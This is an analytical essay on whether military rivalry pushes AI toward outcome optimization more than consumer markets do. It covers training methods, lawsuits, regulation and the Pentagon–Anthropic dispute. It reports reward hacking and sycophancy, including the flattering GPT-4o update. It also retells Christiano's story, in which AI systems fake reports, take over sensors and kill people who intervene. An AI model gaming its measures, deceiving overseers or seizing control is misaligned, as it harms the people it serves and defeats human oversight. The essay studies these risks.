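# Whether rivalry between states favors outcome-optimized AI more strongly than consumer markets do

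## The claim that rivalry between states favors outcome-optimized AI

Some writers on AI risk expect that competition will tend to replace AI systems that stay close to human behavior with systems trained to achieve measurable results. One version of this view holds that military, intelligence and geopolitical rivalry between states pushes harder in that direction than consumer markets do, because a state escapes many of the checks that customers and courts place on a company. Consumer markets here means sales of AI to the public. Sales to firms are a harder case and need separate treatment.

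People train or choose an outcome-optimized system mainly by how well its results score on some measure, whatever methods it uses. An imitation-grounded system gets its behavior mainly from predicting what people would write or do. Current models combine both approaches, so the claim is about which way the balance shifts and why.

### How a model learns from text and from results

Suppose an army wants a program that plans supply convoys, and that it has kept thirty years of plans that its logistics officers wrote.

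The program would start as a general language model. Developers split a very large body of text into short pieces called tokens. During pretraining, the model repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The pretraining score is the loss, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing at each step between two equally likely tokens.

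The army would then continue the same procedure on the officers' plans, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting planner writes what an officer would probably write, including the mistakes. If officers held a fifth of the trucks in reserve, kept convoys off the street with the hospital, and telephoned the receiving unit when an order made no sense, its plans will tend to include the same precautions, even if nobody remembers the reasons for them.

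Reinforcement learning instead updates the planner according to how its plans score, whether or not an officer would have written them. The planner drafts, say, eight plans for the same week, and a simulator scores each by the share of supplies that reach their units on time. The training procedure then makes the choices in plans that score above the group's average more likely, and the choices in plans that score below it less likely. Group relative policy optimization works roughly this way. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the de facto algorithm for training reasoning models on answers that a program can check. After enough rounds, the planner may have dropped the reserve, since idle trucks deliver nothing, and begun to use the hospital street, since it is shorter. It may also have found a good route that no officer had thought of.

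The delivery score is a proxy measure that stands in for the real goal, which is units that can fight. A planner could raise the score without serving that goal by sending sandbags ahead of blood plasma, if sandbags are easier to deliver on time, or by unloading at the depot gate, if the simulator counts the gate as arrival. This is called reward hacking. Where no program can check the answer, developers train a second model on human preferences and use it to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this stage of training, warns that such a learned score is only an approximation, and that a model in training can find its flaws more easily than those in a fixed computation. A fixed computation can still reward the wrong thing, such as delivering sandbags first, because it scores exactly what somebody specified.

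Rewards don't have to push a model away from human norms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) writes that Anthropic's reinforcement learning stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. The army could likewise deduct points for every convoy on the hospital street, but if the claim about rivalry is right, it would come under pressure to drop that penalty.

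The research organization Ought distinguishes process-based systems, which people build from steps they understand and supervise, from outcome-based systems, which are optimized end to end on final results. A process-based planner would forecast what each unit consumes, list the open roads and assign trucks, and an officer could check each step before anything moved. An imitation-grounded planner is not automatically process-based, because it might produce a whole plan at once, in an officer's style, with no steps to check. Ought prefers process supervision because it works where results arrive too late to learn from, and because it leaves no outcome measure to game. But Ought also explains why systems tend to become outcome-based. If a system has meaningful parts and one overall metric, adjusting all the parts together will almost always improve the metric, but afterward nobody can interpret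 the parts separately. Most real systems fall between the two types, and Ought thought it undecided which approach would dominate. One commenter was less hopeful and expected "strong pressure to optimize end-to-end for the outcome metric" in any concrete deployment. The same commenter saw cost as a pressure in the other direction, because general-purpose modules are cheaper when many users share the cost of training them.

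### How much of current capability comes from rewarded results

Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, a growing share of what models can do has come from training on rewarded tasks. In a review of 2025 quoted by Simon Willison, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributed most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of about the same size. The runs produced large gains in capability per dollar and used computing power that the labs had intended for pretraining.

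In November 2026, OpenAI released figures that fit this account. They show the perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, before any reinforcement learning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Ben Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

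Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) estimates how much open models, whose weights anyone can download, improve without getting better at predicting text. Across 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, capability at a fixed level of text prediction rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. The uncertainty range for that share is 35% to 75%, and Ivanov does not know whether the result carries over to the closed models of the leading labs.

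Spending also moved toward reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, which are scored practice tasks. Alex Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to large labs, was working mostly on reinforcement learning by February 2026.

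Progress from imitation has since sped up again. Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. So at OpenAI the share due to rewards may have shrunk in 2026 even if the amount did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and treats the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a predictor.

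How much training on rewards adds also depends on the task. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment on diagnosing failures in AI training runs. On the hard cases, 1,200 expert demonstrations raised a model's score from 0.31 to 0.785. Adding reinforcement learning then gave no detectable gain on familiar problems and a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. The study, which cost $8.69 in total, is too small to settle much, but in this case the demonstrations already contained nearly everything that raised the score. Epoch AI describes the opposite case, in which reinforcement learning lets a model do tasks it could not do before, however much computing time it had to answer. If the army's officers already plan about as well as anyone can, training on delivery scores will change little and rivals will have little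 to compete over. The claim about states is strongest where human practice is far from the best possible.

### Christiano's argument and his story

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument that measured goals will crowd out intended ones in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some goals are easier to measure over short periods than others. A campaign can count the voters it persuades, but it cannot easily tell whether it helped them work out whom to support. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than crimes it prevented. Trial and error works well on measurable goals, and machine learning lets people try many more strategies. So people will set up proxies for what they want and hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue those proxies.

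This goes well for a while, but then the proxies stop matching the goals. For example, an automated police force keeps complaints low by suppressing them and hiding its own failures. People respond by improving the measures and forbidding the worst abuses, until that work also becomes too complicated for human reasoning and is handed to systems that pursue some measure of their own.

Christiano gives rivalry between states one sentence in this part of the essay, writing that some states may put on the brakes but "will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Sam Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020) describes the mechanism as a collective action problem. A government or firm that declines to use outcome-optimized systems loses influence to those that use them, so each one deploys them even if all would be better off holding back together. Clarke's example is domestic.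 An American police chief knows that a predictive algorithm is biased but keeps it, because dropping it would raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that people might on reflection prefer less crime with a biased algorithm to more crime with only human bias. Clarke accepted the point, which implies that the system that does better on the proxy is sometimes also the better system.

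In 2021 Christiano published a short piece of fiction that covers the military side at much greater length. In it, defense contractors use machine learning to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses it to decide which ones to buy. Everyone expects automated systems to run the drones in a fast war, since people could not follow events. American officials want the boom to move at least as fast in the US as in China, because a lag of even a few years might leave the US irrelevant.

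Before long nobody can evaluate the designs themselves, so people judge them by results. Amazon's shareholders earn returns, products sell, and cities stay safe in elaborate war games. In one game, the drones let the enemy take a city, and they corrupt its communications so that the reports still look fine. The designers respond to this reward hacking by adding satellites and other indicators to the score, and such patches work for a long time. People could still shut down the whole system, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can forecast the consequences well. Eventually the machines take over the sensors that produce the good reports, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene.

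Christiano offered this as a story. He said it assumed a somewhat harder alignment problem and a more competent society than he expected, and that its outcome was worse than the one he expected. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Similar things happen to civilians in the story. An investor's AI adviser puts the client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with its auditors. The military thread differs because stopping means defeat for an army. That is a reason to suspect that rivalry between states favors outcome-optimized AI more strongly than consumer markets do, but neither the essay nor the story contains that argument.

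### Four premises and a comparison

Someone who wanted to argue for it would need four premises.

1. States escape many outside checks, that is, limits that a customer, court, regulator, supplier or legislature places on a buyer or developer. A parcel company whose planner sent trucks racing past a hospital could lose customers and lawsuits, and an army at war might lose neither. The premise fails if courts, legislatures and suppliers turn out to block or alter military systems about as often as outsiders block or alter products on sale to the public.

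2. States can measure strategic results well enough to train and choose systems by them. On-time delivery is easy to score. Whether the supply plan helped to bring an enemy to terms is not. The premise fails if war games, simulations and exercises say so little about real conflict that commanders will not rest a purchase on them. There is an awkward case in between, where the scores are poor and commanders trust them anyway. States would then still acquire outcome-optimized systems, but ones that are good at war games.

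3. Restraint lowers those measured results. Restraint means holding back from an action that would raise the score, because of a norm, a law, doubt or concern for others, as when the planner leaves the hospital street alone and the convoy arrives late. The premise fails if restrained systems do as well as unrestrained ones over the period that buyers look at. Local drivers might, for instance, go on working for an army that keeps its trucks away from their hospital.

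4. Rivalry turns the difference in results into adoption, whether through defeat, through copying or through fear of losing. The premise fails if states know about the better-scoring system and leave it on the shelf for years without paying for it. It also fails if they do adopt it but for reasons unconnected with any rival, such as saving on staff.

The claim is that rivalry between states favors outcome-optimized AI more strongly than consumer markets do. It could be false even if every premise is true, because markets might favor such AI just as strongly. Markets can also give faster feedback, since a company learns within days whether its users stayed, while an army can go decades without fighting a comparable opponent. The recent history of AI training is some evidence against the claim too, because commercial labs made the shift to rewarding results, which Karpathy explains by capability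 per dollar. Much of that effort went into coding and similar work, which the labs sell largely to firms, so it is better evidence about commerce in general than about consumer markets. Still, it sets a baseline that the effect of state rivalry has to exceed. The claim would fail if consumer AI moved away from human behavior as far and as fast as military AI. It would gain support if military systems moved further, and if the gap were widest where rivalry is most intense and outside checks are weakest.

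The claim that rivalry favors outcome-optimized AI is separate from the claim that states race to build AI quickly. A state can race using imitation, by spending on larger pretraining runs to field a planner that writes what a very good officer would write before its rival does. An army can also drift toward outcome-optimized systems slowly, replacing one planner every ten years with whichever candidate scored best. Haste may make the drift worse by cutting into testing, but evidence that states are hurrying doesn't show that they are drifting toward outcome-optimized systems.

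The claim does not imply that AI makes war more likely. Two states could adopt outcome-optimized planners during fifty years of peace, each because it feared the other's, and the planners might even help to keep the peace if they made an attack look hopeless. AI that imitates people faithfully could also make war more likely, for example by passing on an officer's misreading of an enemy exercise before anyone could correct it.

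## Customer, court and regulator checks, and which of them bind the state

The premise that states escape outside checks matters only if those checks restrain companies. Customers, courts and regulators all check companies that sell AI to the public. Courts and regulators push toward restraint, though slowly, while customers often push against it.

### Whether customers reward restraint

A ChatGPT user who dislikes the product can cancel a monthly subscription or open a competitor's app and lose little besides their chat history. The company sees the departures in its usage figures within days. But people leave over things they notice and dislike, such as wrong answers, delays or lectures, and have less reason to leave over flattery.

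On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted screenshots of the model praising absurd business plans and congratulating people on giving up their medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. The company explained that week that it had added a reward to the model's training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that could stop a release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favorable test and trial results.

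This was reward hacking. A thumbs-up was the proxy for having helped the customer, and a model can earn one by agreeing with people. Users helped cause the problem through these ratings, but also helped end it by posting screenshots.

Even after that episode, many customers wanted the flattering model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and so many people protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Some protesters surely missed its warmth or writing rather than its flattery. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) better isolate the effect of flattery. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again, even though it left them surer that they were right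 and less willing to make up with the other person.

Customers have even less reason to leave when the product hurts somebody else. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while the chatbot fueled his delusions about her. Because he was the customer, she had to rely on a court to intervene. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a California court ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked about a week after she sued.

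A state without customers therefore loses less restraint than the premise suggests. Its AI may also still flatter users, since commanders can prefer a planner that agrees with them.

### The lawsuits over users' deaths

An injured person in the United States can sue a manufacturer for negligence or under strict product liability. In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by falling short of it. In a strict liability suit, the plaintiff must show that a defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury, no matter how careful the company was. Under California law, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Lawyers who sue over chatbots tend to plead both negligence and strict liability, because courts have not settled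 whether a chatbot is a product.

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed but left open whether the chatbot was a product (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*). The judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) calls this a landmark settlement for cases of harm from AI. The court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The case ended without a ruling on whether the chatbot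 was defective.

The first such suit against OpenAI came in August 2025. In it, Matthew and Maria Raine alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their 16-year-old son, Adam, from his family and become his "suicide coach", in the words of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death, replying that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

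By June 2026 a San Francisco court had 12 such cases in one coordinated proceeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. Florida also sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general did so on October 14.

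Many of these suits challenge outcome optimization itself. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general treat the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to increase engagement and build dependency. If the attorneys general win, a company will have to pay for optimizing a measure its customers supplied.

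Recent social media cases suggest that such plaintiffs can win even if courts decide that software is not a product. In March 2026 a California jury found social media companies liable for harm to a young user. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, the court had decided that platforms are not products, so the jury never heard the product liability claims and the plaintiffs won on negligence instead.

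Companies have also changed their products before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and in November Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Besides the lawsuits, press coverage and the prospect of new laws also pushed the companies toward these changes.

### What the statutes require of developers

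California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the main duties. Developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer chooses its own safety measures but must then follow what it published, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

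New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. On August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand access to a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also have a model withdrawn from the market.

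How often the AI Office will use those powers is uncertain. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

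Rivalry between states also weakens checks on consumer AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how officials and companies in the United States and China argue that safety rules would hand the lead to the other side. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by individual US states, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Abiri thinks the argument fails on its own terms, partly because leads are short-lived. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But if the argument succeeds politically, consumer AI loses some of its checks, and the difference between consumer markets and state rivalry narrows.

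### Where the statutes stop

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public bodies or private contractors. The reason given in recital 24 is that international law is the more appropriate framework for lethal force and that national security is the member states' responsibility.

The recital also limits the exclusion, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* shows in reproducing it. If the army in the convoy example builds its planner only for military use, the planner is outside the Act. If the army lends it to a civilian agency for flood relief, the agency's use falls under the Act. If a company sells the same planner to armies and parcel firms, the company keeps its duties under the Act, but the armies' own use stays outside it. The exclusion therefore matters most for systems built only for armed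 forces or intelligence services, which are also the systems most likely to learn from military scores.

The national security exception may also be narrower than it looks. Verfassungsblog argues that other laws still apply to excluded systems, that EU case law could limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. Police and intelligence services often share tools, so this could matter more to them than to an army.

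Other AI laws have similar gaps. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not cover national defense. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it so that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity.

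### Suing an army or its suppliers

Suppose the planner sends trucks past the hospital and one of them kills a pedestrian. If a parcel company were running the trucks, the family could sue the company and perhaps the maker of the planner. If the US Army were running them, the family would first face sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Congress gave general consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with large exceptions for decisions that involve official discretion, combatant activities in wartime, and claims that arise in a foreign country. The Army might offer a foreign family a condolence payment, but it would not have to.

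The planner's maker does not share that immunity, but it may have the government contractor defense, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* in 1988. A Marine pilot had drowned after his helicopter crashed during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The Court held that such a suit fails if the United States approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

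Some lower courts then extended *Boyle* to bar nearly all suits over contractors' work in combat operations. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that extension in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a Fluor subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people and wounding 17. The Army found that Fluor had supervised him so poorly that he could borrow tools he did not need for his job and make the bomb inside the base. Winston Hencely, a soldier disabled by the blast, sued Fluor for negligence. The Court voted six to three to let the suit proceed, because the military had neither ordered nor authorized what Fluor did. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) predicted that defense contractors would reconsider their risks and prices.

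Under the ruling, the contractor defense would be weakest for outcome-optimized AI, because the buyer specifies the result and leaves the method open. The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the supplier is not protected. If the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build it, the manufacturer still has to meet a state's safety requirements. An army would be buying in much the same way if it ordered planning software that had to get 95 percent of supplies delivered on time and let it choose the streets. A careful supplier would want the army to approve detailed limits on the software's behavior, or would add some itself.

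That stretches a rule about equipment to cover trained models, and a court might disagree. If an officer approved each route, a judge could treat the route as the military's own decision and dismiss the suit. Congress could also restore the broader protection by statute. Even successful litigation is slow, and Hencely needed almost ten years just to establish that he could sue.

Secrecy stops other cases before they start. The US government can withhold evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1953 after three widows sued over a military plane crash. The government had withheld the accident report as secret. When the report became public decades later, the families found evidence of poor maintenance and little that looked like a military secret. People often cannot prove that an intelligence service harmed them. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed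 a challenge to a surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A person wrongly flagged by an intelligence agency's AI would face the same problem, unlike Adam Raine's parents, who could read their son's chats.

### Checks that only states face

The law of armed conflict also gives armies duties that no parcel company has. They must distinguish fighters from civilians, refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians near their own forces. A planner that learned to run military convoys past a hospital could put its army in breach of the last duty.

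Enforcement depends mostly on the army's own state, whose military lawyers advise commanders and whose military courts try soldiers. The International Criminal Court can step in when a state is unable or unwilling to prosecute, but it has no police and needs governments to make arrests. In March 2025, the Philippines arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte and handed him over to the court on charges from a campaign against drugs. The United States, which is not a member, imposed sanctions that year on the court's prosecutor and several judges. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, and said he did not want such lawyers to be roadblocks to orders.

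The weapons review is the closest thing to premarket approval. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy and has a separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapon systems.

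Reviewers can judge a rifle or a shell by looking at what it does. A trained system is harder to review because its behavior depends on its surroundings and may change with every software update, so the reviewers would have to test it in many situations and again after each change. They might never see the convoy planner or software that only recommends targets, since arguably neither is a weapon or a method of warfare. An Article 36 review can stop a bad system before anyone uses it, which a lawsuit rarely does. But each state conducts its own reviews and does not have to publish the results, and no outside body can overrule it, so a government that wants a system badly enough can approve it without anyone else's agreement. Only a minority of the parties are known to carry out reviews regularly.

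Outcome-optimized AI exposes a different weakness in military justice. A court-martial for a serious crime generally needs a person who intended the harm or was reckless about it. If an AI planner chose the hospital street because it scored well, the officer who approved the plan may have known nothing about the hospital, and the engineers may have known nothing about the city. Strict product liability, the main legal check on consumer goods, avoids this problem because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind.

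Legislatures are the strongest outside check on the armed forces of a democracy, because they control the money. In December 2024 the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not undermine human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Congress has been less willing to stop an operation already under way. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to end US strikes on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. Fear of a rival can also lead legislators to remove restraints. In 2025 the parliaments of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland voted to leave the treaty banning antipersonnel mines, because they feared Russia. Those votes concerned mines, not AI, but they are close to what the premise predicts, since the democracies most exposed to a rival gave up a legal limit they had accepted in safer times.

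Allies can withhold weapons or information. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports to Israel of arms that could be used in Gaza, and it lifted the restriction in November, after a ceasefire. Also in November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats with the United States because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal, but the strikes continued. Allies act quickly, but a state with its own weapons and satellites can do without their help.

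The armed forces also have an internal check that predates AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that American engineers developed formal risk analysis for nuclear systems during the arms race with the Soviet Union, and that military standards still limit acceptable risk. Intense rivalry produced safety rules in that case, which is evidence against a simple version of the premise. Khlaaf and Myers West think people now use the idea of an AI race to justify dropping these rules, and that dropping them would leave the United States with unreliable and insecure systems.

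### Democracies and authoritarian states

Khlaaf and Myers West borrow a distinction from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, between two ways to judge a risk. The first adds up the expected losses to society. The second gives extra weight to harm that falls heavily on one person, so that disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. Starr observed that democracies use both methods, while autocracies and military organizations rely too much on the first, so that their decisions become "rather automatic". An AI system that minimizes total expected losses would decide the same way, unless someone added extra weight for concentrated harm to its score. In a democracy, injured people can insist on that weight through courts and legislatures.

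In China, outside checks on consumer AI are much stronger than those on military AI. The country's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require chatbot providers to meet detailed content standards, and many must register their algorithms with the government. The rules do not apply to organizations that offer no service to the public. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and no independent court or opposition party can challenge what they buy. The Party watches its generals closely for disloyalty and corruption, as its purges of senior officers in 2025 and 2026 showed. Such supervision makes the armed forces obey the Party, but it need not restrain how they treat anyone else. It might still slow the adoption of outcome-optimized AI, because a party that worries about control may distrust a system whose methods it can't predict.

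International courts have little power to restrain a state when other checks fail. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine. Russia, which had left the court's jurisdiction in 2022, ignored the judgment.

### How far states escape outside checks

| Check | Who imposes it | Does it bind a company? | Does it bind a state? | How fast does it act? |
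|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving for a rival product | Customers | Yes, but it can reward flattery | No | Days |
| Liability suits | Courts, when an injured person sues | Yes | Rarely the state itself, sometimes its suppliers | About a week for an emergency order, years for a judgment |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | California and New York | Yes, mainly the largest developers | No | Incident reports within 15 days or 72 hours, penalties later |
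| EU AI Act | European Commission and national authorities | Yes, up to withdrawal of a model | Not for exclusively military or national security uses | Probably months or longer, since talks come first |
| Law of armed conflict | Mostly the state itself, sometimes international courts | Its staff, if they take part in a war | Yes, with weak enforcement | Years |
| Article 36 reviews | The state's own reviewers | Only through what the state will buy | Yes for parties to the protocol, by policy in the US | Before use, if a review takes place |
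| Military justice | Commanders and military courts | Seldom | Individual soldiers | Months to years |
| Legislatures | Elected members | Yes, through laws | Yes in democracies | Yearly through budgets, otherwise slowly |
| Allies | Other governments | Through export controls | Only a state that needs their help | Days to months |

States face no check from customers, though customers were never a reliable check. Safety regulation mostly does not cover systems built only for defense. Lawsuits are a weaker check on states than on companies, but *Hencely* made them a stronger check on suppliers in 2026. States are instead subject to the law of armed conflict, weapons reviews and military courts. These set higher standards on paper, but the state largely enforces them against itself, so they are not fully outside checks.

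The public record suggests that outsiders block or alter military systems less often than consumer products. Users helped get a ChatGPT update withdrawn in three days, and two large companies changed their products for minors while families were suing them. Comparable military cases are rare, apart from suppliers that limit how armed forces may use their models, as Anthropic did in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Secrecy makes the comparison less certain, because an army that rejected a planning system on legal advice would probably not announce it.

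This evidence supports a weaker form of the premise. States face some checks, but they escape most of those that an injured outsider can initiate. This is most true of authoritarian states and of AI systems that are not sold to the public.

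## The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy and its dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can restrain a state without going to court, by refusing to sell or by attaching conditions to the sale. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold the US military to two conditions. The military responded by excluding the company from its supply chain, and the lawsuits that followed made an unusual amount of the argument public.

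### The strategy memorandum of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a six-page strategy for turning the armed forces into an "AI-first" fighting force. The memorandum, issued by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future. Hegseth told officials that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", but he gave no estimate of either risk. He also did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, but his paragraph is about speed, so he could also have meant agreement among offices.

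Hegseth ordered the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office to measure how quickly seven leading projects deploy their software and how long their operational cycles take. One of the projects is developing AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The office must also measure how much people use AI systems and how much those systems contribute to missions. These figures are to be the main basis for deciding which systems to give more money and which to drop. Usage is easier to measure than contribution to missions, but it is also easier to inflate. For example, a unit could raise its figure by running a convoy planner for trips that need no planning.

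A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the things that slow adoption, so the board could waive an internal testing rule.

The Department also wants to field the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The target leaves little time for testing. It is also some evidence against the claim that rivalry between states favors outcome-optimized AI more than consumer markets do, because a military that fields public models within a month gets whatever mix of imitation and outcome-based training the commercial labs chose for their other customers.

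Finally, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that the language would conflict with the safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies common in commercial products, and that some companies might have to consider a split product strategy. If they adopted one, military models could diverge from public ones.

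### Two limits and a deadline

By then the Department had been arguing with Anthropic over such a clause for months. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for the public, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of fully autonomous weapons. Only the contract imposed these limits, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. The Pentagon seemed content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of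 vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

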